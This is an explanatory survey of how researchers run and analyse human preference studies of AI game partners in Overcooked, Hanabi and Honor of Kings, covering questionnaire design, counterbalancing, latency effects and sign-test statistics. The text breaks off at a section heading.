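# Human preference studies of AI game partners: what they measure, how they are run, and where they mislead

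## What a preference study of an AI game partner is

A preference study of an AI game partner is an experiment in which people play a game on the same team as an AI agent, the partner, and then give their opinion of it. The researchers record the team score, the points that participant and partner earn together. They also ask whether the partner got in the way, whether the participant trusted it, and which of several partners the participant would rather have. Groups that train agents run most of these studies, usually to find out whether a new training method works as well with people as it does with other programs. Samples tend to be small, from about 25 to 100 people.

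These studies often use Overcooked or Hanabi. Overcooked is a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. Hanabi is a card game in which each player sees the other's hand but not their own, and may give only strictly limited hints.

### Why the score was not enough

Much of the progress in game-playing AI, including very strong players of Go and StarCraft, came from self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that self-play carries over badly to teamwork with humans, and gave a toy example. In a competitive game, an agent that assumes a perfect opponent expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7 if the human blunders. In a game with a shared payoff, the same assumption leads the agent to aim for the outcome worth 8, and when the human fails to do their part, both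 get 1, the worst possible result.

To test the argument, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch, which earns the team 20 points. The aim is to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out. Each cook has six actions: a step in one of four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The cooks have no action for talking. The difficulty comes from the five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on which way round to walk. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a better position for a different part of the job. In Counter Circuit,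 a pair does better by passing onions over the counter than by carrying them round it.

Carroll and colleagues then hired 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each one an agent to cook with. Some agents had trained by self-play, some within a population of other agents, and some with a model that imitated recorded human games. The agents trained with the imitation model earned significantly more points with people than either other type. This became the standard test, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 later papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with strangers.

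One problem with self-play is that the copies develop private conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a cooking agent whose training partner always brings the onions from the right. If a person arrives from the left, the agent may not react sensibly, because this never happened in training. In Hanabi, agents have learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is safe to play, which no human would guess. In the version of Overcooked used in *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), agents that had trained together succeeded in 100% of games with their own training partners and in 18.75% with unfamiliar ones.

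Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it did not train with. The goal is zero-shot coordination, which is cooperating well with a new partner from the first game, without conventions agreed in advance. Cross-play between programs is easy to run, so most papers report it, but it is less clear whether it predicts results with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) presents a study design to test this. In its moon-landing game, one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

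Measuring the score with real people helps, but the score doesn't show which partner gave way to the other. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their participants came to work around the agents. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup kept to one route even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to stand elsewhere. Two partners can therefore earn about the same score while one is far more tiring to play with. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), for example, found similar scores but unequal ratings in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*.

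### One study from recruitment to pay

Biswas and colleagues' study of NestRL, their training method, is a good example because they document every screen. They recruited 25 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The mean age was 35, and six had never played Overcooked. The first page listed the study's length (about 15 minutes), the pay, the confidentiality rules and the right to withdraw, and participants had to tick a consent box to continue. On the next page, they gave their age, education and experience with the game, so that the researchers could check whether practised players responded differently.

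Participants then receive instructions. This version of the game has three recipes, each needing one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen. The cooks cannot talk, so each has to work out which dish the other is making from their movements. Participants play one practice game with a simple rule-following partner, then two trial rounds of five games with similar partners. These games are excluded from the data so that fumbling with the keys does not affect the results.

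Each participant then plays four main rounds of five games each, two rounds with the NestRL agent and two with PACE, the strongest of the rival methods. The order varies from person to person. After every round, the participant answers eight questions on a seven-point scale. Six come from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and the other two are about how proactive the partner was and how well it adapted. Everyone receives $2.50, plus 62.5 cents for each main round in which the team delivers all five dishes.

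The analysis compares each person with themselves. For every participant, take the rating of NestRL minus the rating of PACE. The paired t-test then asks whether the average of these differences is further from zero than chance would explain:

t = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences (how widely they scatter) and n is the number of participants. NestRL averaged 4.42 on adaptiveness and PACE averaged 2.56, so d is 1.86. With 25 participants, t is 2.53. If the two agents were really equal, a gap at least that large would appear in about 2% of such studies (p = .018).

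Solving for s with the same figures gives about 3.7 points, on a scale where no difference can exceed 6. The differences could not vary that much unless some participants rated PACE as the more adaptive partner, even though the average favored NestRL.

Asking eight questions also raises the chance of a false positive. If two partners were equal in every respect and the items were independent, at least one of the eight would still pass the usual 5% threshold about one time in three. Siu and colleagues also asked eight questions at the end of their study, and they applied a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which raises the standard of evidence as the number of tests grows.

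The Hanabi study ended with those eight questions, which asked participants to compare the two partners, a step that Biswas and colleagues did not include. The 29 participants played three games with one partner and three with another, rated each game as they went, and then answered questions such as "Which agent did you prefer playing with?" Each received a $10 gift card for a session of one and a half to two and a half hours, and the highest scorer received $50 more.

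### Three ways of asking

A Likert item is a statement that participants rate on a fixed scale, usually five or seven points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Participants can answer it quickly, right after a game, while their memory is fresh. But people use the scale differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another person's 6. Participants also rate the first partner before they know how good the others will be, and if they give it a 7 on a seven-point scale, they can't rate a better partner any higher. Averaging the answers also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, which may not be true.

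Pairwise comparison avoids the yardstick problem by asking which of two partners the participant prefers. Researchers can summarize the answers as a net preference. If 60 of 100 people prefer partner A, 30 prefer partner B and 10 have no preference, A has a net preference of 30 percentage points. The answers don't record how strong each preference is, so a slight leaning counts as much as a strong aversion. They also don't record how good either partner is, so a partner can win even if participants dislike both. Siu and colleagues captured some of the strength of preference by letting people answer on a seven-point scale from "strongly prefer first agent" to "strongly prefer second agent". The number of pairs also grows quickly, from one pair with two partners to fifteen with six.

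With six partners, a full ranking is more practical because one question puts them all in order. But it also hides the distances between partners, forces participants to order partners they could not tell apart, and relies on a memory of the first partner that may be half an hour old. Simmons and colleagues have a particular reason to want rankings, because cross-play also ranks agents and two rankings can be compared directly, whereas points and ratings have no common unit.

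### Where the questions come from

Most of the items come from robotics. *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) describes ways to measure fluency, "the coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team". Some of the measures are objective, such as the time the human spends idle. Others are statements for the human to rate: the team worked fluently together, the robot was trustworthy, the robot was committed to the success of the team. Siu and colleagues took most of their items from this line of work. So did *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a study of Overcooked partners that explain their actions. The table sorts some typical items by subject.

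| What the item asks about | Wording | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | "The AI agent was better than me at this game." | Sarkar and colleagues |
| Intentions | "I understand the agent's intentions." | Siu and colleagues |
| Communication | "Which agent understood you better?" | Siu and colleagues |
| Trust | "I trusted the AI agent in making good decisions." | Sarkar and colleagues |
| Getting along | "The agent frequently got in my way." | Zhang and colleagues |
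| Playing again | "I would like to collaborate with this AI in future Overcooked tasks." | Sarkar and colleagues |

The communication row fits only loosely, because the only messages in Hanabi are hints and the usual version of Overcooked has none. A question about understanding is the closest these studies come to measuring communication. The last row is a stated preference, so agreeing has no consequences for the participant. A revealed preference is a choice that does have consequences, such as whether to play the next game with the partner or alone.

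Questionnaires also differ in length. Zhang and colleagues used seven items, while *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used one, "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team." Few groups have checked whether their items measure what they are meant to, though *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) attempts this with 409 people.

### Design choices and what they guard against

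Carroll and colleagues had each person play with only one partner (a between-participant design), while Biswas and colleagues had each person play with all of them (a within-participant design). The within-participant design needs fewer people, because a generous rater tends to score every partner higher, which cancels out when the partners are compared. It is also the only one that lets participants compare partners directly. But it does not suit every question. The explanation study assigned each person to a partner that gave no explanations, written ones or spoken ones, and participants who had already read the explanations could hardly have unlearned them before playing with a partner that gave none. To keep the groups equal, the study assigned participants in blocks of six, two to each version.

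Many studies mix the two. Zhang and colleagues had each of their 73 participants play in one kitchen with all six partners. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) had 30 people play in three kitchens with each of three partners and fill in one questionnaire per partner. Using one questionnaire per partner saves time, but a partner that does well in one kitchen and badly in another gets a single blended rating.

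Blinding means hiding from participants which partner they have. In the State Blocking study, the screen labelled every partner "AI", regardless of how it was trained. Biswas and colleagues describe a page telling participants that each of the four main rounds brings a different partner, although there were only two agents. This may or may not have been deliberate, but it gave people no reason to carry a judgment over from one round to the next. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 94 people played Hanabi with another person and with two artificial agents. They learned what kind of partner they had played with after the games but before the questions, so prejudice about AI could affect their ratings but not their play.

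The order in which participants play with the partners also matters, because people tire and improve as they play. Counterbalancing spreads the possible orders evenly over the participants, so with two partners, half the people start with each. Zhang and colleagues, with six partners and 73 participants, could not cover all 720 possible orders and drew one at random for each person. The 94 Hanabi players followed only four of the six possible orders because both artificial agents had to fit into one session, so the human partner always came first or last.

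Participants clearly learn over repeated games. In the study by Siu and colleagues, scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first, and the researchers attributed this to participants adapting their play. Counterbalancing keeps such gains from favouring one partner if it covers everything that changes. All of Sarkar and colleagues' participants played in Cramped Room first and Coordination Ring second, so practice could explain part of any difference between the two kitchens.

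Two distortions remain. The halo effect is the tendency of one strong impression to influence others. Teams delivered 79.6% of their dishes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, and full rounds earned a bonus, so a participant who had just earned one may have been more willing to call the partner adaptive. The demand effect is the tendency to give the answer the experimenter seems to want. A participant who has answered "How well did your AI partner adapt to your actions and strategy?" after the first round knows what the study is about and will be looking for adaptation in the second.

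### What a rating might be taken to measure

If a participant strongly agrees that "the agent frequently got in my way", that is good evidence that the participant felt obstructed. It might also be evidence of how the partner behaved, which researchers can check because the game records every move. The State Blocking study logged collisions for this purpose. Ratings and logs can disagree, since people may notice and remember more collisions when they are losing than when they are winning.

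A participant's description of an agent can differ from what the agent actually does. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, one participant wrote that the best agent "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future". The agent had no memory, so it responded only to the current state of the kitchen and could learn nothing about the person it was playing with. Another participant complained that it sometimes broke up a rhythm the two had found. The praise was no doubt sincere, and "adapted" may be a fair word for quick reactions, but the agent had not adjusted to this particular person over time.

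The broadest claim is that a rating shows the partner's ability to cooperate with people in general. This requires the result to hold for other people, other kitchens and other copies of the agent. Zhang and colleagues trained eight copies of each agent from different random starting points and picked one at random for each participant, so that a method's ratings would not depend on a single unusually good copy. Variety among people is harder to arrange. Sarkar and colleagues sorted their 25 participants by the convention each mostly followed in Coordination Ring, and 20 fell into the same group, so a partner that could handle only that convention might have pleased four-fifths of the sample.

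## Rating a partner that talks: the Overcooked language-agent study

The cooks in most Overcooked studies cannot talk, so participants can judge a partner only by its moves. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave both cooks a chat channel. They asked 60 people to rank three partners separately on communication accuracy, word-action consistency (whether a partner does what its messages say) and overall performance. Participants ranked a fast partner with a weak language model above a slow partner with a stronger one, even on communication accuracy.

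### A kitchen with a chat channel

Liu and colleagues also made the cooking harder. Cooks have to chop onions, tomatoes and lettuce before putting them in a pot. The four soups have different ingredients. "Bob Soup", for example, needs one tomato and one lettuce. A finished soup that stays in the pot for 25 seconds burns and sets the pot on fire. Orders appear on a list and expire after 60 or 70 seconds. The team earns 15 or 20 points for each order it serves in time and loses 5 for each one that expires. A round lasts 100 seconds.

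Participants could pause the game and type, or speak while it ran, and the partner could reply in text or speech. Some messages give a number ("Chop 3 tomatoes"), but what people say in a busy kitchen is often incomplete, and they may only hint at what they want by warning that an order is about to expire. If someone asks for chopped tomatoes and then says "one more", the partner has to remember the first request to understand the second, and do so before the orders expire.

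The study used four maps. Ring and Bottleneck test general teamwork. Partition puts a wall of counters between the cooks so that neither can finish an order alone. Quick has more orders at once and faster movement.

### The agent and its cut-down versions

Large language models can interpret such messages, but in 2023 the capable ones took several seconds to answer, so Liu and colleagues divided their Hierarchical Language Agent into three parts. The Slow Mind is GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI. It rewrites each incoming message as a plain instruction, so that a request for the first soup on the list becomes "Cook Alice Soup". It also writes the agent's chat messages and checks from time to time whether the agent has finished the instruction. The Fast Mind, a compressed version of Meta's smaller Llama 2 model, picks the next task from a list of 21, such as chopping a lettuce or serving a soup.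 The Executor is an ordinary script that turns the task into steps around the kitchen.

The Fast Mind acts on the participant's original words until the Slow Mind has rewritten the instruction. In the human study, 84% to 88% of these early choices matched the ones the agent made once it had the rewritten instruction, so acting early rarely did harm.

Because the smaller model sometimes picked poor tasks, the researchers added a filter. For each available task *a* in the current state of the kitchen *s*, the agent computes a score U and takes the task with the highest one:

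log U(a | s) ∝ log P(a | s) + α V(a | s)

P is the probability that the language model gives to the task. V is a hand-set value for how much the task helps with the current orders, and α is the weight on V. While an instruction is outstanding, α is small, so the agent mostly follows the participant's wishes. Once the agent has carried out the instruction, α rises and the agent works for points.

At that stage the Fast Mind also receives the Slow Mind's latest chat message as its plan. If the message says the agent will plate a soup, the agent becomes more likely to plate one. The design therefore directly encourages consistency between words and actions, and the rating on that question partly tests whether this link worked.

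To find out what each part contributed, Liu and colleagues built versions with one part missing. The slow-only agent has no Fast Mind, so GPT-3.5 both writes the messages and chooses the tasks. It also lacks the filter, because GPT-3.5 did not supply the probabilities the filter needs. The fast-only agent has no Slow Mind, so Llama 2 does both jobs. It cannot check whether it has finished an instruction and assumes it has after nine tasks. A version without the script got stuck beside the tomatoes in an early test, and the researchers left it out of the human study.

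GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long outdated, so the success rates below are a poor guide to what a language model can do in Overcooked today. It is still difficult to get people to rate a partner's messages separately from everything else.

### Sixty people and three partners

Liu and colleagues divided 60 volunteers into four groups of 15 and gave each group one map. In the preparation phase, every volunteer played at least one round with each of the three partners, chatting and trying things out as they liked. In the competition phase, they played exactly one round with each and aimed for the highest possible score. They ranked the partners after each phase.

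The table gives the average team scores in the competition phase, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Map | Slow-only agent | Fast-only agent | Hierarchical Language Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 (29.1) | 92.5 (21.7) | 114.4 (19.4) |
| Partition | 33.0 (27.1) | 57.7 (37.9) | 100.3 (36.4) |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 (35.6) | 103.8 (30.6) | 130.3 (19.7) |
| Quick | 60.8 (48.5) | 71.2 (50.2) | 117.2 (45.3) |

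Teams scored highest with the full agent on every map. Averaged over the four maps, they scored about 116 points with it, 81 with the fast-only agent and 69 with the slow-only agent. The gap between the latter two ranged from almost 25 points on Partition to 1.4 on Bottleneck, a tenth of the value of one soup.

The game logs show what went wrong with the slow-only agent. Only 27% of the soups it served matched an open order, compared with 85% for the fast-only agent and 100% for the full agent. On Partition, a pot caught fire in nearly half of the slow-only agent's rounds.

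Liu and colleagues report the rankings as net preferences. They combined the results from the two phases for the communication questions but reported them separately for overall preference.

| Question | Full agent over fast-only | Full agent over slow-only | Fast-only over slow-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication accuracy | over 20 points | over 20 points | about 20 points |
| Word-action consistency | over 20 points | over 20 points | about 20 points |
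| Overall, preparation phase | over 30 points | over 30 points | about 30 points |
| Overall, competition phase | over 30 points | up to 50 points | about 30 points |

The lead over the slow-only agent was largest in the competition phase. A likely reason is that participants were then playing for points, so a partner that let soup burn bothered them more. But the competition always came second, so participants had also had more time to get tired of waiting.

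### What the questions asked, and what the agents could say

The full questionnaire had six rankings: effectiveness, assistance, responsiveness, communication accuracy, consistency and overall performance. The accuracy item covered "whether the information conveyed by the AI player is correct", but not whether the partner understood what the participant said. The consistency item covered whether the partner's answers matched its actions.

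The fast-only agent was prompted to be polite, helpful, enthusiastic and friendly, but its messages were otherwise unrestricted. The other two agents' prompts were similar but added a step. While an instruction was outstanding, these agents first had to summarize what they had done, and were warned to be honest and not make anything up.

The agent did send false messages. In a scripted test, it talked about a burning pot when none was on fire. In another, also shown on the project's website, it announced that Bob Soup was almost ready after the team had served that soup and had no more orders for it. The agent was trying to cook another Bob Soup at the time, so its message matched its actions but was wrong about the orders. A careful participant should therefore have marked it down for accuracy but not for consistency. The three partners ranked in the same order on both questions, so the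 published rankings provide no evidence that participants drew this distinction.

The partners ranked in the same order on all six questions, after both phases. The full agent may have been better in every respect, but a halo effect would produce the same result, and it is hard to rule out when the order never changes.

Liu and colleagues do not say whether participants knew which agent the researchers had designed, in what order they played with the three partners, or whether that order varied. If everyone played with the full agent last, practice could explain part of its lead. The preparation phase would have reduced this problem, because participants tried every partner before the scored rounds.

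Participants also used the chat channel very differently. Of the four players whose games Liu and colleagues show on the website, one never sent a message, two typed and one spoke. The silent player could still read the partner's messages and judge whether they were true, but could not find out whether the partner followed instructions. The speech-recognition software sometimes got the speaking player's words wrong, so an apparent misunderstanding by the language model might have been a transcription error.

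### The command tests

Before the human study, the researchers tested how well each agent understood instructions. They wrote ten commands of each of three types and gave each command five times. An agent passed a command if it completed the task within 60 seconds in at least three of the five attempts. The numbers in brackets in the table are average times in seconds, with a failed command counted as 60.

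| Type of command | Example | Slow-only | Fast-only | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Please chop 3 onions." | 40% (47) | 60% (40) | 100% (13) |
| Hint | "Bob Soup is about to timeout!" | 60% (40) | 60% (33) | 90% (17) |
| Ambiguous reference | "One more please." | 70% (40) | 30% (50) | 70% (28) |

Of the tests in the table, ambiguous commands come closest to testing conversation, because the agent has to connect one message with another or with the list of orders. The slow-only agent and the full agent each passed 70% of them, and the fast-only agent passed 30%. Yet participants preferred the fast-only agent's communication to the slow-only agent's by about 20 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the slow-only agent's delays, based on what participants told them.

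The tests do not show that the participants were wrong. The slow-only agent passed 17 of the 30 commands and the fast-only agent passed 15, which is close to a tie. The tests also measured whether an agent carried out commands, while the accuracy question asked whether its messages were true, and an agent can misunderstand a request and still describe the kitchen correctly.

The study doesn't include a count of true and false messages. The researchers had recordings of the games, so they could have compared each message with the state of the kitchen at that moment. They could also have measured consistency by checking each announced action against the moves that followed. With these counts, they could have reported how closely the ratings tracked what the agents actually said.

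### Waiting for an answer

The delays were long for such a short game. In the competition phase, the slow-only agent took an average of 6.9 seconds to respond, the fast-only agent 3.0 and the full agent 1.0. Three exchanges with the slow-only agent could use up a fifth of a round.

Delay could have lowered the accuracy ratings in at least three ways. People who are tired of waiting may mark a partner down on everything. The delay also reduced the score, which may have lowered the ratings in turn. Finally, delay can make the messages themselves inaccurate. "The soup is nearly ready" may be true when the model starts writing and false seven seconds later, when the pot is on fire, and a participant would be right to mark that message down.

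Liu and colleagues' data could help separate these explanations. On Bottleneck, the two cut-down agents earned almost the same score, so if participants still preferred the fast-only agent's messages there, the score was probably not the reason. Response times also varied with participants' internet connections. If irritation or stale messages were the cause, participants with slower connections should have ranked the slow-only agent lower for accuracy. The published results include neither comparison.

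Even then, the comparison would not isolate delay, because the two agents also differ in their language model, their filter and their instructions for writing messages. A better experiment would change only the wait. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 54 people in virtual reality. Each participant ran errands that involved talking to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. All the characters used the same language model but replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The researchers rotated the delays from person to person, so no character was always the slow one.

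Although the delays were unrelated to the quality of the answers, participants rated the slowest characters significantly lower than the fastest ones on "This agent was reliable, competent, and interactive", and were less willing to talk to them again. When they picked a favourite, 31 of the 54 chose a character that had replied in 1.5 seconds and 11 chose one that had taken 6.5.

However, the effect on competence ratings was much smaller than the effect on perceived speed. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the remaining variation a factor accounts for, was 0.42 for ratings of response time and 0.07 for competence. The competence item contains the word "interactive", and a participant could reasonably consider a slow character less interactive, so some of the apparent spillover may come from the wording.

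Slower answers can get better ratings. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for writing tasks or for advice, with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. The people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Many participants took the pause as a sign that the system was thinking, although some with long waits became frustrated or began to doubt that it was reliable.

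The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. Maslych and colleagues used speech, where a pause of several seconds is awkward, and their participants experienced all three delays and could compare them. Tan and colleagues used text and gave each person only one delay. Their participants also had no time-sensitive task, such as keeping food from burning, while they waited. Overcooked is closer to the Maslych experiment in most respects, but because the results disagree, researchers cannot correct accuracy ratings for delay by adding a fixed amount. It would be safer to have other people rate the messages afterwards, without delays, each beside a picture of the kitchen at the moment the message appeared.

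### How much evidence is a 20-point lead?

Liu and colleagues report no significance tests for the preferences, but a rough calculation is possible with hypothetical figures. Suppose 60 people each prefer one of two partners. A net preference of 20 points then means that 36 people prefer one and 24 prefer the other, because (36 − 24) / 60 = 0.20.

The sign test asks how often a split at least this uneven would occur if everyone had chosen by tossing a fair coin. For a majority of m among n people, the probability is

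p = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The 2 at the front is there because either partner could have come out ahead.

| Net preference | Split among 60 people | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 36 to 24 | about 0.16 |
| 30 points | 39 to 21 | about 0.03 |
| 50 points | 45 to 15 | well under 0.001 |

With 60 people, a 20-point lead would turn up by chance about one time in six, and the split has to reach 39 to 21 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The full agent's overall lead of more than 30 points therefore looks solid. The communication results are weaker. The most surprising result in the study, the fast-only agent's lead of about 20 points over the slow-only agent, could plausibly be luck.

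Pooling the two phases does not solve this problem, because the sign test assumes that every answer is independent. Sixty people who each answer twice give 120 answers, and if the split stayed the same, at 72 to 48, the formula would give a p of about 0.04. But someone who preferred the fast-only agent's messages after the preparation phase will probably prefer them again half an hour later. If everyone repeats their first answer, the second set adds no information.

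How much the second set adds depends on r, the correlation between a person's first and second answers. The 120 answers are worth about as much as

120 / (1 + r)

independent ones. If r is 0, the sample really does double. If r is 1, it is still 60. With r at 0.5, the answers are worth 80 people, and a 20-point lead gives a p of about 0.09. A simple way to avoid the problem is to combine each person's two answers into one before running the test.

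There is also some doubt about the number 60. Liu and colleagues report that a pot caught fire in 0.118, 0.059 and 0.029 of the competition rounds with the three partners. These figures match 8, 4 and 2 rounds out of 68, and no whole number of rounds out of 60 produces them. A few extra participants or repeated rounds would explain the mismatch and would have little effect on the table above.

### How often a partner should speak

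Besides accuracy and speed, people care whether a partner that talks says too much or too little. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated home where two partners fetch objects together, for example to put cupcakes and juice on a coffee table. Each partner sees only what is nearby, and sending a message takes a turn it could have spent walking or searching.

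Their agent treats speaking as one possible action among others. It first lists the things it is unsure about, such as whether its partner has already searched the kitchen, and arranges them as a tree in which every path is one possible situation. It then scores an action *a* in each situation S:

U(S, a) = L(S) × G(a) − λ C(a)

L is how likely the situation is, G is how much the action would help if the situation were real, and C is the action's cost, which depends on distance for a walk and on length for a message. λ sets how heavily cost counts. A language model estimates L and G. The agent sends a message only if that scores higher than any other action. In trials between programs using GPT-4o mini, it sent an average of 1.7 messages per task, while four rival agents sent between 6 and 10.

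Twelve people then worked with three versions of the agent: the selective one, one that never spoke, and one that had to send a message before every physical action. After each version, they answered four questions on a seven-point scale: whether the agent's actions suited their intentions, whether it was helpful, whether it was efficient, and whether they trusted it.

The selective version had the highest average on all four measures. Its lead over the silent version was significant for trust and for suiting the person's intentions. Its lead over the version that always spoke was significant for helpfulness and efficiency. In interviews, one participant said of the silent version, "There was no collaboration at all." Another said the constantly speaking version "talked too much, and my workflow was constantly interrupted".

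Teams took an average of 72.4 steps to finish the task with the selective version, 75.7 with the silent one and 114.3 with the one that always spoke. Seo and colleagues describe the silent version as needing substantially more steps, but the difference is only about 4%. The constant messages clearly slowed the team down. The team was nearly as fast with the silent partner as with the selective one, yet people trusted the silent partner less. As with the Overcooked partners, the way an agent communicated affected how people felt about it beyond what the team achieved, although the mismatch between team results and trust ratings was more visible here.

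The sample of twelve people was small, and Seo and colleagues report no correction for testing several questions at once. The two alternatives to the selective version were also extreme. A partner that speaks before every action would annoy almost anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether two messages per task are better than five. It also doesn't show whether the selective version did well because it spoke rarely or because it spoke at the right moments. Adding a fourth version that sent the same number of messages at random times would help separate these two explanations.

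*Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) had already reported, using the same household benchmarks, that people trusted an agent more when it communicated in natural language. The newer study adds that more talk is not always better.

Work outside the household simulation supports the same conclusion. In *When2Talk* (2026), passengers in an automated car found an agent less disruptive when it decided whether and when to speak based on what was happening on the road and what they were doing. But in situations where this agent stayed silent, passengers rated the messages from a more talkative agent as more useful, and some valued the confirmation. Asking only about disruption or only about usefulness would have hidden this trade-off.

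In fast games, when a partner speaks can matter more than what it says. *LeagueBot* (2026) describes a voice assistant for beginners at League of Legends, a competitive team game. One player testing a prototype complained that it "suddenly spoke and startled me" during a fight, and the researchers switched off unprompted speech. Players in the virtual reality study *What Can I Do for You* (2026) found one version of a companion helpful but not interactive enough, though a few players in the study preferred to be left alone. An average rating can hide such disagreements, because a moderately talkative partner may get middling ratings both from people who want silence and from people who want conversation.

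### Later studies of partners that talk

Other groups have since asked players about partners that take instructions in ordinary language. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) studied such a companion in the shooting game Arena Breakout: Infinite. Twenty-four regular players compared it with random human teammates, a companion commanded through a wheel-shaped menu, and playing alone. The questions included which option was most enjoyable, which helped them most to win and which carried out commands most accurately. Players favoured the language-based companion for interaction, command accuracy and efficient teamwork. However, the researchers had chosen people who played often and had already used the companion, so they may like it more than newcomers would. The question about commands was also odd for two of the four options, since solo players have nobody to command and a random teammate may never have agreed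 to take orders.

Commercial games now provide much larger samples. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes PUBG Ally, a companion in the shooting game PUBG. Its language model steers a faster control layer, much as the Slow Mind steers the Fast Mind in Overcooked. The developers trained the companion on records from nearly 39,000 sessions with real players. Among survey respondents whose play was confirmed by game records, positive answers about recommending the companion exceeded negative ones by 25.1 percentage points. Players rated only this companion and did not choose between it and another, so the figure is not a net preference and cannot be compared with the 20 or 30 points in Liu and colleagues' study.

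Delay also affects which partners people rate. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 20 volunteers played Overcooked with several agents. The researchers left out ProAgent, an earlier agent that consults a language model before each action, because the wait would have been too long for a real-time game. That was sensible, but it means that human ratings of Overcooked partners come mostly from agents fast enough to include.

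Some researchers now have a language model do the rating. *CollabBench* (2026) gives a model a profile of the player and a record of an Overcooked game, and asks it to score how well the AI partner interacted, ignoring whether the team completed its task. This removes two of the likely influences on Liu and colleagues' participants, because the model does not have to wait for replies and should not reward a partner for winning. But the record includes the partner's internal reasoning, which a human player never sees. A partner that reasoned well about what the player wanted but then said nothing useful could get a better score from the model than from the person it played with.

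## Rating commands and enjoyment in Honor of Kings

Chat messages can contain almost anything, so it is hard to work out why a participant rated them well or badly. Honor of Kings, a five-against-five game owned by the Chinese company Tencent, lets players communicate more simply, by dragging a signal onto a small map to show teammates where to go. In 2023, Tencent researchers used these signals to study how well people and agents follow each other's commands. In 2024, they trained a partner to help players reach their own goals. Players liked it much better than the original agent, although they won slightly less often with it.

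### How the game works

Two teams of five play on a symmetrical map. Each player controls one hero from a pool of more than 100. Three lanes connect the two bases, and the jungle between them contains monsters that players kill for resources. A team wins by destroying the crystal in the other team's base. Matches in these studies took 10 to 20 minutes. Players need to react quickly in fights and agree on where to be, for example whether to gather at the dragon or defend a lane.

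### Deciding which commands to follow

In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a command as having three parts: where to go, what to do there and how long to spend on it. They divided the map into 144 squares and set the time limit at 20 seconds, because players in recorded matches finished about 80% of such moves within that time.

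Their agent has three networks. The first learned from matches played by the top 1% of players to predict where a hero will be 20 seconds later, and the agent uses this prediction as its own command. The second carries commands out. It started as a copy of WuKong, Tencent's strongest agent for the game, and earned an extra reward for moving towards the commanded square. When this reward was large, the agent completed nearly every command but lost many more matches, because some commands led it to its death. The researchers weighted the reward so that the agent completed 82% of commands.

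The third network, the selector, chooses among the commands that the agent has received. It estimates what each one would earn:

R = (rewards on the way) + β × (rewards after arriving)

The rewards include gold, kills and damage to enemy buildings. The researchers set β to 2, which doubles the weight of rewards earned after arriving, because walking to the dragon achieves little if the team cannot kill it in time. The agent follows the command with the highest estimated value, which includes later rewards, and chooses again after 20 seconds.

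When the agent follows a human's command, it uses only the location and chooses its own action there. If a player signals an attack, the agent may therefore arrive promptly but do something other than attack.

Gao and colleagues compared this selective agent with three others. One ignores commands and sends none, one follows a command at random, and one follows the nearest command. The nearest-command agent played only in tests between programs. In 600 matches each against WuKong, the selective agent won 57.8% and the agent that ignored commands won 49.2%. The two that followed commands indiscriminately won less often, the nearest-command agent 39.5% and the random agent 18.5%.

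### What thirty experienced players thought

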